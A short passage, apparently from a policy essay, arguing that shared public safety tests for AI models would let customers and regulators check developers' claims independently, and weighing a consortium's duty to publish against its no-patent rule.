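This version would not have saved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own tests had already found the fault, but the company needed a way to correct it, and a rival would keep that kind of technique to itself. But if existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, as the 2026 Singapore group believes, better public tests could still help. Customers and regulators could run them without relying on the developer's word, and a developer that expected this would have a stronger reason to use the methods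 it already had.

In such a consortium, the duty to publish would matter more than the no-patent rule. The rule would assure members that nobody could later charge them for using a test they had helped to pay for.
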